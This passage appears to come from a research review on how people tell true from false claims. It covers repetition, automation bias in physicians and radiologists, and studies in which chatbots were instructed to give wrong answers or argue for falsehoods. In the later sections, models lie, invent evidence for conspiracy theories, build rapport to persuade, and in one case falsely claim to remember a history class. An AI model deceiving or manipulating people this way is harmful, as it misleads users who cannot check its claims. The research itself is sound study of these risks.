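Most of the statements were also obscure. Few people know whether *Othello* was Verdi's last opera (it was not), so a reflective person who stopped to think would usually have remembered nothing that contradicted the statement, and CRT scores should make little difference. The seventh study is a better test because it used political headlines, which people can often judge from general knowledge. CRT scores did not predict susceptibility there either, but repetition raised the headlines' average rating only from 1.92 to 2.01 on a four-point scale, which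 left little susceptibility for any trait to reduce.

Ability might also have two effects that cancel out. De keersmaecker and colleagues considered that more able people might be more susceptible to repetition, because people with better memories should process a repeated statement more fluently. But more able people also tend to know more facts that contradict false statements. The studies cannot separate these possibilities.

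Repeating a claim lowers people's threshold for accepting it, whether it is true or false, so repetition harms truth discernment most when someone repeats only falsehoods. Suppose a student accepts 60 percent of new true statements and 24 percent of new false ones, for an average of 42 percent, as in the first study. If repetition adds 22 points to both, the difference stays at 36 points. If a propagandist repeats only the false statements, the student accepts 46 percent of them and the difference falls to 14 points.

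### Doctors who received planted errors

Doctors have more at stake than students judging trivia, and more relevant training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations even when other information contradicts them. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

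Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could also choose to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps proposed.

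| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians must have chosen the correct diagnosis in only about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors, compared with 90 percent for physicians who received sound advice on the same cases. Accuracy probably fell further among the physicians who actually read the flawed recommendations.

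The trial had no group without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the 14-point difference came from physicians leaving knowledge unused. Correct recommendations may have raised the scores of the physicians who received them, and a physician who missed a diagnosis after bad advice might have missed it without any advice. Part of the difference could therefore be help that one group did not get, rather than harm from the errors. The trial does show that 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output did not fully protect physicians from bad output.

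### Protection from experience

Experience offers some protection, at least in reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and classified them on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

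| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones, but even they were right less than half the time. All three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not see that its senior radiologists were better at catching errors.

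The estimates are rough because each group had only about nine people. Radiologists also differ in more than experience, and senior ones may feel freer to disagree. Still, experience helped much more here than in the studies of repetition, where knowing the answer did not stop repeated statements from seeming truer. This may be because an experienced radiologist can rate an image almost as soon as she sees it, and can then compare her rating with the AI's suggestion. A beginner who is still unsure of the rating when she reads the suggestion has much less reason to doubt it.

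### Wrong answers to puzzles anyone can check

The doctors and radiologists might have lacked some of the knowledge they needed, but this explanation is much less plausible for the experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). All seven questions were CRT puzzles, reworded so that people could not rely on remembering the answers. Solving them takes only school arithmetic and careful reading.

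Participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. On a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem, a faulty chatbot would confidently answer 10 cents, although adding the two prices would expose the mistake.

The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. People who could use the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of a machine's answer "cognitive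 surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

The 80 percent figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles without the chatbot and 31.5 percent with a faulty one, a loss of 14.3 points. If the loss came entirely from the 52.8 percent of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, it lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3 / 52.8). In many of the other cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong by themselves. A 27-point loss is still large for puzzles that people could check with a line of arithmetic.

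Following the chatbot may have been reasonable. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that performs better on average can be the best policy, and participants had no way to know that the researchers had made this one give wrong answers half the time.

### Whether able or motivated thinkers resisted more

Across all the experiments, which included 1,372 people, those with higher fluid intelligence or a higher need for cognition resisted the chatbot's wrong answers more often. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed its wrong answer 73.2 percent of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 percent, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1 percent. Excluding that last category, a typical person followed the wrong answer about 79 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave's estimates imply that this rate would be about 58 percent for someone one standard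 deviation higher in fluid intelligence, about 63 percent for someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and about 94 percent for someone one standard deviation higher in trust in AI.

Results from the individual experiments are less consistent. In the first, people with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow a wrong answer once they had seen it. People with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often, but there was no reliable sign that they were better at rejecting its errors when they did. In the second, neither trait predicted whether people followed the chatbot. Trust in AI was a strong predictor in both experiments.

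Fluid intelligence probably helped because more intelligent people could solve the puzzles. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will notice that the chatbot's answer is different. This protection depends on having one's own answer, so an intelligent person should lose it when a question falls outside her knowledge. This may also be why intelligence helped here but not against repetition. A repeated statement contains no calculation to check, and people usually do not notice that repetition has made it feel more familiar.

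### Paying people, and telling them when they are wrong

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people reason more carefully. Half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The rest received neither. Every participant also had one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

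| Puzzles solved | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot gives the correct answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot gives a wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share of its wrong answers that they rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. The share of its correct answers that they accepted also rose slightly, from 87.6 to 92.2 percent. If feedback had only made people suspicious of the chatbot, they would have accepted fewer of its correct answers. In signal detection terms, their d′ for the chatbot's answers rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while their acceptance threshold changed much less and stayed very low.

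Rewards and feedback may not be a remedy for cognitive surrender, because they raised accuracy by 22 points even without a chatbot, as the first row of the table shows. With rewards and feedback, the faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy by 19 points compared with working alone. It lowered accuracy by 12 points among people without rewards. Each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between 19 and 12 is too uncertain to show that the damage grew, but there is no sign that it shrank. People rejected more wrong answers largely because they were solving more puzzles, and the chatbot continued to lead them away from answers they could have found themselves.

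In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut the share of puzzles that people solved without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong from 20.4 to 12.1 percent.

### Lacking knowledge and failing to use it

A wrong answer does not show whether someone lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, so Fazio and colleagues tested people's knowledge with a quiz afterwards. Payment and feedback offer another test. Because 20 cents does not teach arithmetic, an improvement would indicate that people already had the skill. The 22-point gain without the chatbot suggests that people given neither payment nor feedback failed to solve at least a fifth of the puzzles despite being able to. The 36 percent that people still got wrong could reflect missing skill or a wrong answer that stayed tempting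 despite the reward. A comparable test for the physicians would be to give the same six cases to a third group without AI.

People who lack knowledge need teaching, a reference work or an expert, while those who already have it need a reason to consult it. Giving them that reason raises r in the illustrative model, and it can be much easier than supplying the knowledge. Fazio recommends pausing to ask whether a claim is true and what one already knows about it. She reports that asking people to explain how they know a headline is true or false made them less willing to share false headlines. Littrell and his colleagues found that their explanation exercise did not reduce belief in fake news, but belief is a different outcome from willingness to share. Someone who fails to explain how she knows a headline is true may still believe it but hesitate to share it.

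Another possibility is to tell people when an AI system's answer deserves more scrutiny. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began in 2026, shows physicians the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This should help them concentrate on the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. However, an operator who wanted to mislead physicians could make the system show high confidence in its false answers.

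Prompting people to think also has limits, even when they know the answer. De keersmaecker and colleagues cite an experiment by Unkelbach and Greifeneder in which people learned whether each statement was true as they judged it, and repetition still made them more likely to call it true. Having people commit to an answer before they see anyone else's might work better. A physician who had written down her own diagnosis would at least notice that the chatbot disagreed, and could then look for the reason. This would do little for a physician who had no idea what the diagnosis was.

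## AI advisers arguing about physics and probability puzzles

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers with a short explanation, which people could accept or reject. An adviser who is trying to persuade can also answer doubts, offer new reasons and flatter the listener. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge claims in such conversations. In four experiments, people answered puzzles alone and then discussed some of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right. Before each conversation, the researchers knew which answer the person favoured and how sure they were.

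### The puzzles and the conversations

The 30 questions, each with two options, covered physics (15), probability (6), general facts (5) and logic (4). The researchers looked for questions that people often get wrong. When 90 students tried them, they got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing.

Some of the puzzles require only careful thought. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, when was the jar half full? The answer is day 9, as anyone can check by doubling, though many people think of day 5. Other puzzles depend on a fact. For example, which way does a helium balloon move inside a car that accelerates forwards? It moves forwards, because the heavier air piles up at the back and pushes the balloon ahead. Someone who doesn't know this will probably think of how her body sinks back into the seat, and thinking harder about that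 will only make her surer of the wrong answer.

Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers then chose five of the questions for each participant to discuss with an AI adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each. The first four were among those she had answered most confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser agreed with her on two of these and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question, it always argued against her answer. After each conversation, she answered the question again.

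The adviser was usually a language model from OpenAI. Its instructions allowed it to lie and told it to build rapport. Participants had agreed to some deception, and the researchers warned them that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

The researchers also controlled the adviser's track record. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In some experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they could see how reliable the adviser had been.

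| Experiment | People persuaded | Adviser | Told the correct answers? | Confidence in own answer before the final conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 21% |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | 23% |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a one-line hint | Half of them | 95%, always in a correct answer |
| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | 90% |

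Experiments 1 and 2 ended with a question the person was very unsure about, while Experiments 3 and 4 ended with one she was confident about. In every experiment except the third, the adviser was right in about half of the final conversations.

### Whether people yielded more often to the truth

If people can judge arguments, an adviser should persuade them more often when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. The difference is the truth advantage. To measure it, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which people could not have inferred the answer from the adviser's track record. These were each person's first conversation and the final conversations from Experiments 1, 2 and 4. The table covers only conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the person.

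| | Average confidence beforehand | Adviser won when right | Adviser won when wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conversations (290) | 90% | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| Final conversations (387) | 47% | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

People who were sure of their answers gave way to correct advice more often than to incorrect advice. Those who were less sure gave way to both about four times in five. The signal detection measure d′ was 0.66 in conversations where people were sure and 0.11 in those where they were less sure and had almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. The threshold for accepting advice was low in both cases (−0.58 and −0.83).

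The conversations changed accuracy little. In Experiment 1, 51 percent of people answered the final question correctly before the conversation and 47 percent did afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a similar pattern in another experiment, in which 44 percent of people without AI admitted that they did not know an answer, compared with 3 percent of those with it.

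Across all these conversations, Jones and colleagues estimated that the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for someone 50 percent confident in her answer and about 17 points for someone 90 percent confident. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but the evidence for the pattern was fairly strong (p = 0.003).

Some of this effect may come from the questions rather than the people, since people felt surer about some puzzles than others. In Experiments 1 and 2, a fifth of the final conversations were about whether a passenger flying over Ireland at 30,000 feet on a clear day could see both coasts at the island's widest point. She could, but working that out requires knowing how wide Ireland is and how far away the horizon is at that height. The sourdough puzzle came up in 81 of the opening conversations and only five of the final ones. Low confidence may therefore partly be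 a sign that a question can't be settled by thinking alone. The statistical model allowed some questions to be more persuasive than others, but it did not allow the truth advantage to differ between them.

### Whether confidence stands for knowledge

Confidence is a poor measure of knowledge here, so these results do not show that only people who know the subject can resist false arguments. People were wrong on 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

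The choice of puzzles explains much of this. The researchers chose puzzles where intuition often gives the wrong answer, so many people felt sure for bad reasons. Confidence usually tracks accuracy better on ordinary questions, so it would be a better guide there to what a person knows.

Even so, the adviser had more trouble persuading confident people when they were right than when they were wrong. It talked people out of correct answers about 82 percent of the time when they were 50 percent confident, but only about 60 percent of the time when they were 90 percent confident. For people with wrong answers, the same rise in confidence lowered the adviser's success rate only from 83 to 77 percent. This would be expected if many confident people with correct answers had good reasons for them, while those with wrong answers had reasons that stopped seeming convincing once someone explained the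 correct answer.

The language model may also have been better at defending true answers than false ones. Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer is usually the one a model would give if nobody told it what to argue. The model used calculations and scientific principles more often when it argued for true answers, and was more likely to begin by saying that it understood the person's view when it argued for false ones. A persuader with equally good material for both sides might have had a smaller truth advantage. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to explain their answers before the conversation, which would show who had good reasons and who had guessed.

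### Conversation compared with a bare hint

Experiment 3 was the hardest test for the adviser. Its final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants had a conversation with the adviser, while the others saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer.

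Forty-two percent of people changed their minds after a conversation, and 17 percent did after the hint. The researchers estimated that under 3 percent would have switched by chance. Some correct answers were presumably right by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the ones people were surest of, so the conversations probably made some people give up answers they had good grounds to believe.

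The 42 percent figure may be low for an adviser that never wavers, because GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded to the person, almost always when it had to defend a falsehood. Across the experiments, it conceded 54 percent of the time when its assigned answer to the sourdough puzzle was day 5, which is hard to defend to anyone who does the doubling. GPT-5, which replaced it in Experiment 4 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, conceded in none of 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped the puzzles with the most concessions, but on the remaining puzzles GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6 percent of conversations where it was assigned a false answer. Excluding concessions from the pooled data slightly weakened the overall truth advantage but strengthened its link with confidence.

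Conversation also gave people something to judge. For participants in Experiment 3 who received no feedback, the researchers compared the opening questions on which the adviser disagreed with them.

| | Adviser won when right | Adviser won when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

The hint moved people towards the false answer at least as often as towards the true one, although they were very confident in these answers. Conversation made the adviser far more persuasive when it was right and somewhat more persuasive when it was wrong. Someone who is wrong about the balloon may never have thought about the air in the car, so an adviser who explains it gives her a fact she was missing, whereas an adviser arguing for a false answer has to overcome what she already understands.

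This supports the suggestion in the section on graduate science questions that an argument can make judging easier by supplying premises. But the comparison was exploratory, and on people's first question in this experiment the difference between true and false arguments was small (65 and 59 percent). Also, a reader who cannot check the premises, such as the lawyer reading about stainless steel, could not tell that the missing fact was true.

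### Human persuaders

In Experiment 4, some participants played the adviser. They had already answered the puzzles themselves and got the same instructions as GPT-5, but they had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. When the adviser disagreed with the person in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the person 83 percent of the time and human advisers 50 percent. In the final conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 78 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63 percent when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 65 and 33 percent for human advisers.

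The truth advantage was 32 points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The study included only 123 final conversations with human advisers and 140 with GPT-5.

Human advisers seem to have struggled to defend answers they thought were wrong. When an adviser had to argue against an answer that both people had given, he won 74 percent of the time if his assigned answer was true and only 26 percent if it was false. When he argued for his own original answer, he won 56 percent of the time if it was true and 43 percent if it was false. Language models have little or no such difficulty, so experience with human liars may be a poor guide to them.

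Many human advisers also lacked the knowledge to explain a correct answer. When they argued for the truth, they made false statements, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. A listener who rejected a true answer because of a bad explanation judged the explanation sensibly but reached the wrong conclusion.

### Track records, with and without feedback

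A person who cannot judge an argument can still judge an adviser by its past performance. People in the experiments did this only when the researchers told them the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of final conversations that the AI adviser won.

| | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
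| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

In Experiment 2, an adviser that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In Experiment 3, people were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and a good record again made an adviser more persuasive only with feedback. Without feedback, the bad adviser's apparent advantage, 48 to 38 percent, could easily be chance.

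People followed the adviser readily from the start, and feedback mostly lowered their trust. In the opening conversations of Experiment 1, an adviser with a mixed record won 77 percent of its first disagreements and 54 percent of its fourth. For an adviser that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56 to 35 percent. In Experiment 4, GPT-5's success rate was 90 percent with a good record and 55 percent with a mixed one. Human advisers gained little from a good record (51 percent, compared with 45 percent for a mixed one), possibly because of how they explained their answers.

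Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, offer a reason why people without feedback might fail to learn. They propose that people judge advisers by how often they agree with them, especially on questions where they feel sure. If a judge is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on two-option questions they agree with probability

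ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the judge is right 70 percent of the time. She will agree with a perfect adviser 70 percent of the time and with one who is always wrong 30 percent of the time, so she can tell them apart. If she is right only half the time, she will agree with every adviser half the time, however good or bad he is.

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 70 percent of the time. Even without feedback, participants learned which advisers were accurate. In further experiments, people who shared an adviser's errors misjudged how reliable the adviser was, because they took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

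Jones and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment so that the adviser's agreement carried no information. Exactly half of the confident answers chosen for the opening conversations were wrong, and the adviser agreed with exactly half. Outside an experiment, people are usually right more than half the time on questions they feel sure about, so they could learn something from agreement. They would learn least in subjects they know nothing about, where they most need to know whom to trust.

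People picked up some clues. In Experiment 2, they rated the adviser that had always been right as incorrect less often than the others, and they had given in to false arguments less often in the opening conversations. But they followed the bad adviser just as readily on the final question. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

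### How much feedback people need

Feedback also has to change people's beliefs about the adviser. In a separate experiment, 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the system had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3 percent of the estimates did not change from one trial to the next.

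They compared the changes with what a standard rule for learning from evidence would recommend. The rule treats a person's starting belief as if it rested on a number of earlier observations, S. If she starts with an estimate of p and then sees c correct answers and f failures, her new estimate should be

(S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

On average, people's estimates moved about half as much as the rule recommends, but the estimates that did change moved by about the right amount. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged estimate does not prove that a person learned nothing. With S = 10 and a starting estimate of 80 percent, one correct answer should raise the estimate to only 81.8 percent, and many people would not bother to move a slider for such a small change. One wrong answer should lower it to 72.7 percent, so rounding is a less likely explanation when an estimate stays the same after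 a wrong answer.

People can learn from experience how to interpret an AI system's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used that confidence to predict whether the system's answer was correct. Their predictions improved over repeated trials when the system was overconfident or underconfident, and even when high confidence meant that it was more likely to be wrong.

The same rule helps explain one of the stranger results. In Experiment 1, people deferred 61 percent of the time to an adviser that had just been wrong four times. If they initially believed it was right 80 percent of the time, with S = 10, four failures should have lowered their estimate to 57 percent. They were also very unsure of their own answers, so they had almost as much reason to believe the adviser as themselves. With a weaker starting belief (S = 2), their estimate should have fallen to 27 percent,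 and they should have kept their own answers.

Similarly, the 67 percent in Experiment 3 had good reason to trust the adviser over their own confidence, so the result is not a sign of pure gullibility. They had just learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong and that the adviser was right about all four. Their trust let the adviser mislead them on the fifth question. Anyone who relies on a track record can be misled by an adviser that is honest until an important question comes up.

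Participants who noticed that an adviser was unreliable could not tell why. In Experiment 1, those whose adviser was always wrong thought it was about equally likely to have made mistakes or to have been told to mislead them. The cause matters because a system that makes honest mistakes may still be reliable on other questions, while one instructed to deceive will be wrong wherever its operator wants.

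Feedback this quick and certain is rare. If an adviser persuades the lawyer that a welded steel tank will not rust, she may wait years to find out, and any rust could then have several causes.

### Need for cognition and expertise

In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition with three statements, including one about whether the person finds learning new ways to think exciting. The adviser succeeded about 3.9 percentage points less often with people who scored one standard deviation higher. The researchers suggest that a willingness to think carefully helps people resist a fluent argument.

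However, resisting an adviser is useful only when the adviser is wrong. The 3.9 points are an average over true and false arguments, and the researchers did not report the two separately. If people with a higher need for cognition resisted both equally, the adviser's success in the first conversations would fall from 82 to about 78 percent when it was right and from 60 to about 56 percent when it was wrong, and accuracy would stay at 61 percent. The result therefore fits a higher acceptance threshold and better discernment equally well.

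The researchers also asked people how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, on a five-point scale from none to advanced. People who reported more study were slightly more accurate on the puzzles in that subject and slightly more confident, but no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues conclude that expertise may be less useful against persuasion than a willingness to think carefully.

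This is weak evidence against the value of knowledge. Only 3 percent of the ratings were in the top category, and accuracy differed by less than two percentage points for each unit of the measure, so people's reports of how much they had studied captured little of what the puzzles required. Knowledgeable people should also accept more true arguments and fewer false ones. If they did both, the effects would cancel out in a measure of how often they changed their minds. A better test would quiz people on the relevant physics and compare their responses to true and false arguments.

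### Adding a persuader to the model

In the illustrative model, a person uses her knowledge to settle a share d·r of claims, and g is her accuracy on the rest. A persuader changes g. If she follows the adviser with probability f on claims she cannot settle, he wins with probability d·r + (1 − d·r)·f when he is right and (1 − d·r)·f when he is wrong. The truth advantage is the difference between these probabilities, d·r.

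For the first conversations, this gives a d·r of 0.22 and an f of 0.60 / 0.78, or about 0.77. For the final ones, d·r is 0.03 and f is about 0.80. On this reading, people who could not settle a question followed the adviser about as often in both cases, and only the number of questions they could settle differed. A model with two unknowns can always fit two numbers, so the similar values of f are at most weak evidence for this reading.

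If f is 0.8, g falls to 0.2 when the adviser argues for the false side and rises to 0.8 when it argues for the true side.

| Share she could settle (d) | Follow-through (r) | Accuracy alone (g = 0.5) | Adviser for the false side (g = 0.2) | Adviser for the true side (g = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 0 | Any | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

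When domain knowledge (d) is 0.6, raising reasoning ability (r) from 0.5 to 0.9 improves accuracy by 0.12 for a person working alone and by 0.19 for a person facing a dishonest adviser. When d is 0, the person facing the dishonest adviser is right 20% of the time, however carefully she thinks.

The table's figures are optimistic for a person who knows something, because they rest on the assumption that nobody can talk her out of an answer she has settled. The results for confidently correct people in Experiment 3 suggest that an adviser can. If the adviser reverses one in five of these answers, her accuracy with d = 0.6 and r = 0.9 falls from 0.63 to 0.52.

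These figures come from short conversations with participants, mostly psychology students, who had no money at stake, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately afterwards. Other experiments, in which AI systems argued for conspiracy theories, quiz answers or false headlines, used different people and topics. With higher stakes or more time, f might be lower, and feedback can also lower it. After four confirmed errors in Experiment 1, the adviser's success rate on the final question was 61 percent. At that rate, a person with d = 0 would be right about 40 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the false side, which is still worse than tossing a coin.

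## AI arguments for conspiracy theories, quiz answers and false headlines

Anyone who works through the doubling can tell when the sourdough jar was half full, whatever an AI adviser says, but most disputes about facts can't be settled by reasoning alone. Nobody can deduce what a government did in secret or which ship Darwin sailed on. Three teams of researchers have had AI systems argue for true and false answers to questions like these. Some participants knew little about the question and others probably knew the answer, so the experiments give some idea of how much people's own knowledge helps them tell true answers from false ones.

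### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. Each person then had a text conversation, typically five to ten minutes long, with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so models that argued for a theory were almost always arguing for something false.

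The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Experiment and model | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
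| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Costello and colleagues found that models free to invent evidence were not consistently more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when arguing for them. In the first two experiments, the models moved people about as far towards the theories as away from them. In the fourth, Gemini was more persuasive arguing against the theories, Claude was more persuasive arguing for them, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for them.

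Arguments for the truth were more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7 percent of those who heard the case for it moved that far toward it. Arguments for the truth also had a larger effect on what people would say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people who would post in support of them by 24 percentage points, while the most effective model arguing for them raised it by only about 9. People may want more evidence before repeating a claim than before believing it.

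Participants could check very little of what the models told them. One person was 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the person's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims. Careful thought alone could not have shown this person that the evidence was invented. Nor did people generally find the false arguments weak. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories 4.1 out of 5 for strength and the arguments against them 3.8.

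The experiments deliberately excluded people with firm views, including those most likely to know enough to settle the matter. The participants therefore resemble the unsure people in the puzzle conversations, where the truth advantage was only 3 points. The study is good evidence of how people judge arguments on subjects they know little about, but it cannot show whether knowledge would have protected them.

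The study by Costello and colleagues also cannot show whether reflection would have made a difference, because the personal traits it reports on do not include CRT scores or knowledge of the subject. The closest trait is education. More educated people moved slightly less (by 1.6 points, on a measure that adds movement towards the theories to movement away from them), while people who trusted AI more moved more (by 5.4 points per standard deviation). Like the need for cognition result in the puzzle conversations, this measure cannot show discernment because it does not separate the two directions.

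### Quiz answers with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested people who already knew many of the answers. They gave 888 people ten two-choice questions each and paid them for correct answers. About two-thirds of the questions tested general knowledge, and the rest asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others discussed each question by chat with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money by steering them to an assigned answer. The assigned answer was correct about half the time. Web searches were banned.

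| | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. People got 75.3 percent right alone, 83.6 percent when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

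Claude's arguments did not make quiz takers any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Quiz takers chose the right answer 82.4 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and the wrong answer 44.9 percent of the time when Claude argued for it, a truth advantage of 37.5 points. People working alone chose the right answer 70.2 percent of the time and the wrong one 29.8 percent, a larger difference of 40.4 points. What quiz takers knew before the conversation can therefore explain their truth advantage.

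The illustrative model leads to the same conclusion. For people who talked to Claude, a truth advantage of 37.5 points corresponds to a d·r of 0.38. For those who talked to a human, d·r was 0.40. The probability of following the persuader on questions they could not settle, f, was about 0.72 with Claude and 0.63 with a human. This suggests that Claude was better than people at persuading the undecided, and that knowledge protected quiz takers about equally well against both. The model is too simple to prove this, but it is consistent with the finding that Claude's lead over human persuaders did not detectably depend on how many people could answer a question alone.

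The published conversations show why careful people could still be misled. One question asked whether the Beagle was the ship on which Darwin made his scientific voyage. Claude, instructed to argue that it was not, replied that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. Claude had swapped the two ships, and nothing in the message revealed the error. Claude also claimed to remember the answer from a history of science class, which anyone who suspected they were talking to a machine had reason to doubt.

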